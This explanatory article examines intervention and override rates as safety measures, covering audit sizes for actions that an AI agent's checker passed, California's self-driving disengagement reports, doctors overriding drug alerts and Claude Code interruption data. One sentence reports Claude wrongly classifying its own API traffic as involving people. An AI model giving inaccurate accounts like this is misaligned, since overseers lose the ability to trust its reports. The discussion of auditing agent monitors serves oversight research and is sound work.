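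An operator can also compare the two agents by weighting their errors. Turan gives a false alarm a weight of 1 and a missed catastrophic action a weight of 50. If every miss were catastrophic, Agent A's errors would total 182 and Agent B's 4,510. Agent B would have the lower total only if a miss had a weight below about 0.8. The weights are a judgment, but if an operator publishes them, other people can substitute their own.

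OpenAI tests its internal monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and it audits current traffic. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) similarly combines fixed tests with monitoring and adversarial audits.

### How many passed actions to audit

Planted cases may not resemble the unsafe actions an agent proposes, so operators also need to examine a random sample of the actions the checker passed. Often the sample will contain no misses, but that doesn't prove the checker missed nothing. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives a formula for the same problem in small medical trials.

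If a share m of the passed actions are unsafe, the chance that n randomly chosen ones are all safe is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives the highest miss rate that a clean audit leaves plausible, at 95 percent confidence:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Solving for n gives the number of actions to audit:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − m)

| Highest plausible share of unsafe actions | Actions to audit, with no misses found | Time at one minute each |
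|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 5 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 50 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 499 hours |

Tightening the limit tenfold takes about ten times as much work. Still, even the smallest audit, of 299 passed actions, would usually distinguish the two agents. It would have about a 94 percent chance of finding at least one miss by Agent B's checker, and about the same chance of finding none by Agent A's. Reviewing the 100 blocked actions as well would show that 18 percent of Agent A's blocks were correct, compared with 90 percent of Agent B's.

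Precise estimates require much larger samples when there are some misses. According to *How many to sample?*, a guide to monitoring animal welfare, if the true rate is 1 percent, an inspector needs 29,799 observations to show with 95 percent confidence that it is no higher than 1.1 percent.

The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every unsafe action they examine. If they recognise only 80 percent, a clean audit of 299 actions puts the upper bound on the miss rate at 1.25 percent instead of 1 percent. Planted cases can measure the auditors' catch rate too.

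Operators can do fewer reviews by auditing only the actions that could do harm. Suppose these make up a tenth of everything the checker passes. If an audit of 299 of them finds no misses, that limits their miss rate to 1 percent and the overall rate to 0.1 percent. Sampling from all passed actions would take 2,995 reviews to reach the same overall limit. This works only if the other actions are harmless, unlike many of the project-file edits that auto mode left unchecked in AmPermBench.

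## How have intervention rates served as safety metrics in practice?

Intervention rates have a weak record as predictors of harm. For over a decade, California collected them from companies testing self-driving cars, but it stopped in 2026. Doctors override most of the drug warnings they see, often with good reason. As people gain experience with coding agents, they interrupt the agents more often, even though they also let them do more unsupervised. In each case, the rates became more useful when someone also recorded why people intervened or what happened afterwards.

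### What California asked companies to report

From 2014, companies testing self-driving cars on California's public roads had to report their "disengagements" once a year. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a disengagement in a car with a safety driver meant switching off the automated mode because the system had detected a failure or the driver had to take over immediately for safety. In a car without a driver, it meant switching off the automation to protect the occupants or the public. Companies also reported their test miles and the reason for each disengagement.

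*Safety Challenges and Analysis of Autonomous Electric Vehicle Development* (2023) covers 621 disengagement reports and 3.7 million test miles from 2014 to 2018. The frequency of disengagements over those miles varied greatly between companies, according to *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024). *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) reports that the lowest rate of any company in 2019 was 76 disengagements per million miles, or about one every 13,000 miles.

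Companies tested autonomous vehicles in California for more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, nearly half of them without a driver, according to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announcement *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). The DMV gives no total for disengagements there and warns that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

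The reports also left out a growing share of the driving. Companies didn't have to report simulations, tests on private roads or in other states, or commercial service under a deployment permit, so the reports mostly excluded the cars that carried the most passengers. Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service under a deployment permit, drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025.

### Why the rates were hard to compare

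Companies tested their cars on different roads, and the reports showed whether each disengagement happened on a highway or a street, but not how many miles the cars had driven on each. A company could therefore lower its rate by testing on quieter roads, and nobody could correct for this using the reports. *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics* (2020) similarly criticizes most public reports for not relating disengagements to time and distance, so five disengagements might have occurred over 10 miles or 10,000.

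Companies could also interpret the definition differently. The Assembly's version covers only failures and takeovers needed for safety. But in its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the new rules, the DMV describes the old requirement as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. If a safety driver took the wheel to pull into a petrol station, a company would report a disengagement under the broader reading but not under the narrower one.

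Company policy affected the rate too. *Safety Case Templates* notes that a company might change the threshold at which its system disengages automatically, or change the technology within a year. A company that tells its safety drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble will report more disengagements than one that tells them to wait, although its tests are probably safer. If the public ranks companies by their disengagement rates, it rewards companies for telling drivers to wait.

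### Disengagements and crashes

*Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) matched California's crash reports from 2015 to 2019 with its disengagement reports and found 41 disengagements that were part of a crash. In 19 of them, the safety driver had taken over as a precaution, and another 16 were reactions to a reckless road user nearby. None of the 41 resulted from a fault in the car's perception, hardware or software, although disengagements of that kind seem most likely to show that a car isn't ready.

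The companies' disengagement reports were missing even some disengagements that ended in a collision and appeared in the crash reports.

Those 41 cases can't show how many disengagements prevented a crash. *Initial Indications of Safety* describes earlier research that concluded 68 percent of disengagements happened in situations that would otherwise have led to an imminent collision. If that figure applied to all testing, most disengagements would have been necessary, which is hard to reconcile with the DMV's complaint that companies reported too many routine ones. The researchers may have studied a different mix of disengagements, and they had to judge what each car would have done if nobody had taken over.

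Crash counts are also a flawed measure of the technology. Other parties were at fault in 94 percent of the crashes from 2014 to 2018, but a self-driving car can contribute to a crash that is legally someone else's fault. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) cites a finding that in the most typical crash, the automated car stops suddenly and another vehicle hits it. A cautious stop can therefore cause harm, as some of the filter interventions did in simulations.

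A disengagement can also cause a crash. In October 2021, a rounding error in a Pony.ai test car made a diagnostic check wrongly report that the car had lost track of its location. The automated system shut down, and the car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds. A yearly count of disengagements would not distinguish this false alarm from a takeover that saved someone's life.

A count of disengagements leaves out the times when a system should have stopped but didn't, and these include some of the worst failures. In October 2023, a human driver struck a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car stopped, but then moved again and dragged her 20 feet when it should have stayed where it was.

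None of these studies shows that companies with lower disengagement rates later had fewer crashes. The individual reports were more informative than the rates because researchers could use the stated causes to separate precautionary disengagements from those caused by technical faults.

### What replaced the reports in 2026

California ended disengagement reporting with rules the DMV announced on April 28, 2026, in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The rules took effect in stages. The DMV wanted to stop companies from overreporting routine events and focus on those that affect safety. Companies must now report several narrower measures.

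| Measure | What counts | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction stops the system from driving reliably | Testing and deployment |
| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and can't continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, in person or remotely | Testing and deployment |
| Hard braking | A car slows by at least 3 metres per second, braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more | Testing only |
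| Crashes | Any crash that federal rules require companies to report | Testing and deployment |
| Distance | Total miles travelled | Testing and deployment |

Police officers can also issue a notice when a self-driving car breaks a traffic law, and the company must pass it to the DMV.

These measures should be harder to distort than disengagements. Hard braking has a numerical definition, so it doesn't depend on how nervous a safety driver is. But it isn't always a fault, because a car should brake hard to avoid hitting a child. A company could also improve its figures by making its cars brake too gently.

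An immobilisation is a better measure of harm, because a car stuck in a traffic lane obstructs other people whatever caused it to stop. During a blackout in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes. Before the new rules, the DMV learned of such events only from news reports and social media. Even under the new rules, a long stop doesn't count if the car eventually drives on by itself.

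On November 17, 2026, the DMV banned Waymo's cars from California's freeways and called them an "imminent hazard", as Kelety (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. It did so because of particular incidents in which robotaxis drove through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. A car may drive through a construction zone without braking hard, getting stuck or detecting a fault, so it could do this repeatedly without raising any of those three counts.

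### How often doctors override drug warnings

Hospital software acts as a checker when it warns doctors that a prescription looks dangerous, for example because two drugs interact badly. Doctors can usually override a warning and prescribe the drug anyway, and the override rate is the share of warnings they reject. A high rate could mean that the warnings are poor or that doctors have stopped reading them.

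*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode between 46.2 and 96.2 percent of warnings. In most of the studies, pharmacists or doctors then checked the overrides against published guidelines to judge whether they were appropriate.

| Warning about | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
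|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% |
| Older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |

(The review's summary gives 27 percent as the lowest share of appropriate overrides for kidney warnings, but its own table includes a study with 12 percent.)

More recent work has found similar results. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, estimate that doctors override 79.8 percent of drug interaction warnings. The share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2 percent to more than 90 percent, so the override rate alone is almost useless for judging the quality of doctors' decisions.

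The design of the warnings strongly affects the rate. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital with three levels of alert. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9 percent of the prescriptions that triggered them, warnings stopped 54.2 percent, and reminders stopped 1.0 percent. Together, they stopped 33 percent. Turning off the reminders would raise that figure to 56 percent, even though the system would stop 517 fewer prescriptions.

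A lower override rate can accompany worse decisions. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that doctors at a teaching hospital overrode 88.2 percent of 38,409 "very severe" warnings. Pharmacists recommended a change after only 3.2 percent of the overrides they reviewed. Half of the warnings concerned one combination of blood thinners.

The primary care practices in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* had already screened out many unimportant warnings, and their doctors overrode only 60 percent of the rest. But about 32 percent of the sampled overrides were inappropriate. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the primary care sample came from the 62 doctors and other prescribers who overrode most often, and a pharmacist's recommendation is a different test. Still, removing unimportant warnings should raise the share of overrides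 that are inappropriate, since the remaining overrides are more likely to involve a real danger.

### Do overrides predict harm to patients?

Inappropriate overrides predict harm. Five of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed looked for drug injuries, and all five found more after inappropriate overrides. In one, covering six intensive care units in 2016 and 2017, reviewers judged 81.6 percent of 2,448 overrides appropriate. Definite or potential injuries followed 2.74 of every 100 appropriate overrides and 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate ones. Inappropriate overrides made up less than a fifth of the total but accounted for about 58 percent of these injuries.

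The total override rate does not show this difference. Suppose doctors at two hospitals override 80 of every 100 warnings, but 4 of those 80 overrides are inappropriate at one hospital and 48 at the other. At the injury rates above, the first hospital would have about 2.7 injuries per 100 warnings and the second about 8.8.

Getting doctors to accept more warnings may not help patients much. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, combined eight studies with 43,413 patients in total. The studies compared care with and without drug interaction warnings. The warnings roughly doubled the odds that a doctor would change a prescription. The odds of the injuries they were meant to prevent fell by an estimated 14 percent, but the uncertainty range ran from a 44 percent fall to a 34 percent rise, so it is still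 unknown whether the warnings protected patients.

### What happened when hospitals removed warnings

The best evidence for removing low-value warnings comes from a randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units in 2018 and 2019. The units switched, in random order, to a system that warned only about high-risk drug interactions. Patients received an average of 35.6 high-risk drug combinations per 1,000 doses before the switch and 26.2 after it. The researchers estimated a 12 percent reduction after adjusting for differences between units and patients.

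This supports the idea that doctors pay more attention when they see fewer warnings. However, four of the nine units had no interaction warnings until the trial added them, which may account for some of the improvement. The trial's main result is also a count of risky combinations, which may not rise and fall with injuries.

Hospitals can't safely use the override rate alone to choose which warnings to remove. Van der Sijs found in *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts* that turning off interaction warnings hospital-wide was problematic because doctors differ in drug knowledge and departments differ in how closely they monitor patients. A specialist who manages an interaction every day may correctly override the warning each time, while a new doctor in another department needs it.

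Showing that a warning is useless also takes many cases. Wong, Wright and colleagues (2017) compared a commercial warning system with an older one in *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit*. The commercial system produced far more warnings and overrides, but the researchers found no injuries after 43 overridden warnings about drugs that patients should never take together. By the formula for a clean audit, that result is still compatible with an injury rate of up to 6.7 percent after such overrides.

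### Why experienced users interrupt agents more often

In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, experienced users interrupted the agent in nearly twice as many turns as new users did. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. Yet experienced users were also more likely to let the agent run without any approvals. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was above 40 percent.

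These trends can go together because interruptions replace refusals. Suppose 10 turns in 100 go wrong. A new user who must approve each action refuses a bad one in 6 of those turns and interrupts 2 others, so the interruption rate is 2 percent. An experienced user who has turned the prompts off interrupts 7 of the 10, which raises the rate to 7 percent even though this user catches one fewer bad turn. Interruptions can therefore rise as users' trust grows, but the rise doesn't prove that supervision has improved.

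Anthropic thinks experienced users also have a better sense of when to step in. It adds that they may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that some of the increase in automatic approval may come from people who never liked being asked for approval, which was Claude Code's default at the time. People who reach 750 sessions are also a selected group, since those who didn't trust the agent may have stopped using it.

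Anthropic's own staff showed the opposite trend. Between August and December 2025, their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic interprets the fall as greater independence with better results, and the rise among experienced customers as active monitoring. Both interpretations are plausible, but an overseer can't learn much from the direction of the change alone if either a rise or a fall can be a good sign.

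### What the agent data leave out

The study doesn't compare interruptions with the damage agents caused, so it can't show whether a high or low rate predicts harm. Claude classified both why people interrupted and whether the staff's tasks succeeded. When Anthropic manually checked Claude's similar classification of its API traffic, it found that Claude had sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

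Approval rates are also distorted because users choose which prompts they see. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of Claude Code users had turned off the checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The 97 percent approval rate covers only the prompts users still saw.

Recording the reasons makes the data more useful. Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. About 35 percent of these stops offer the user a choice between approaches, and only 11 percent ask for approval or confirmation before an action. Most stops therefore help define the task and have little to do with danger. Users may interrupt an agent less because it asks good questions, or because it asks so many that they never have time to interrupt.

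Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because this would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". The study supports the point about friction, since many users turn approvals off as they gain experience, but its evidence on safety is weaker. A better test would randomly assign similar users either to approve each action or to let the agent run and interrupt it when needed, then compare how much damage the agents cause in each group.
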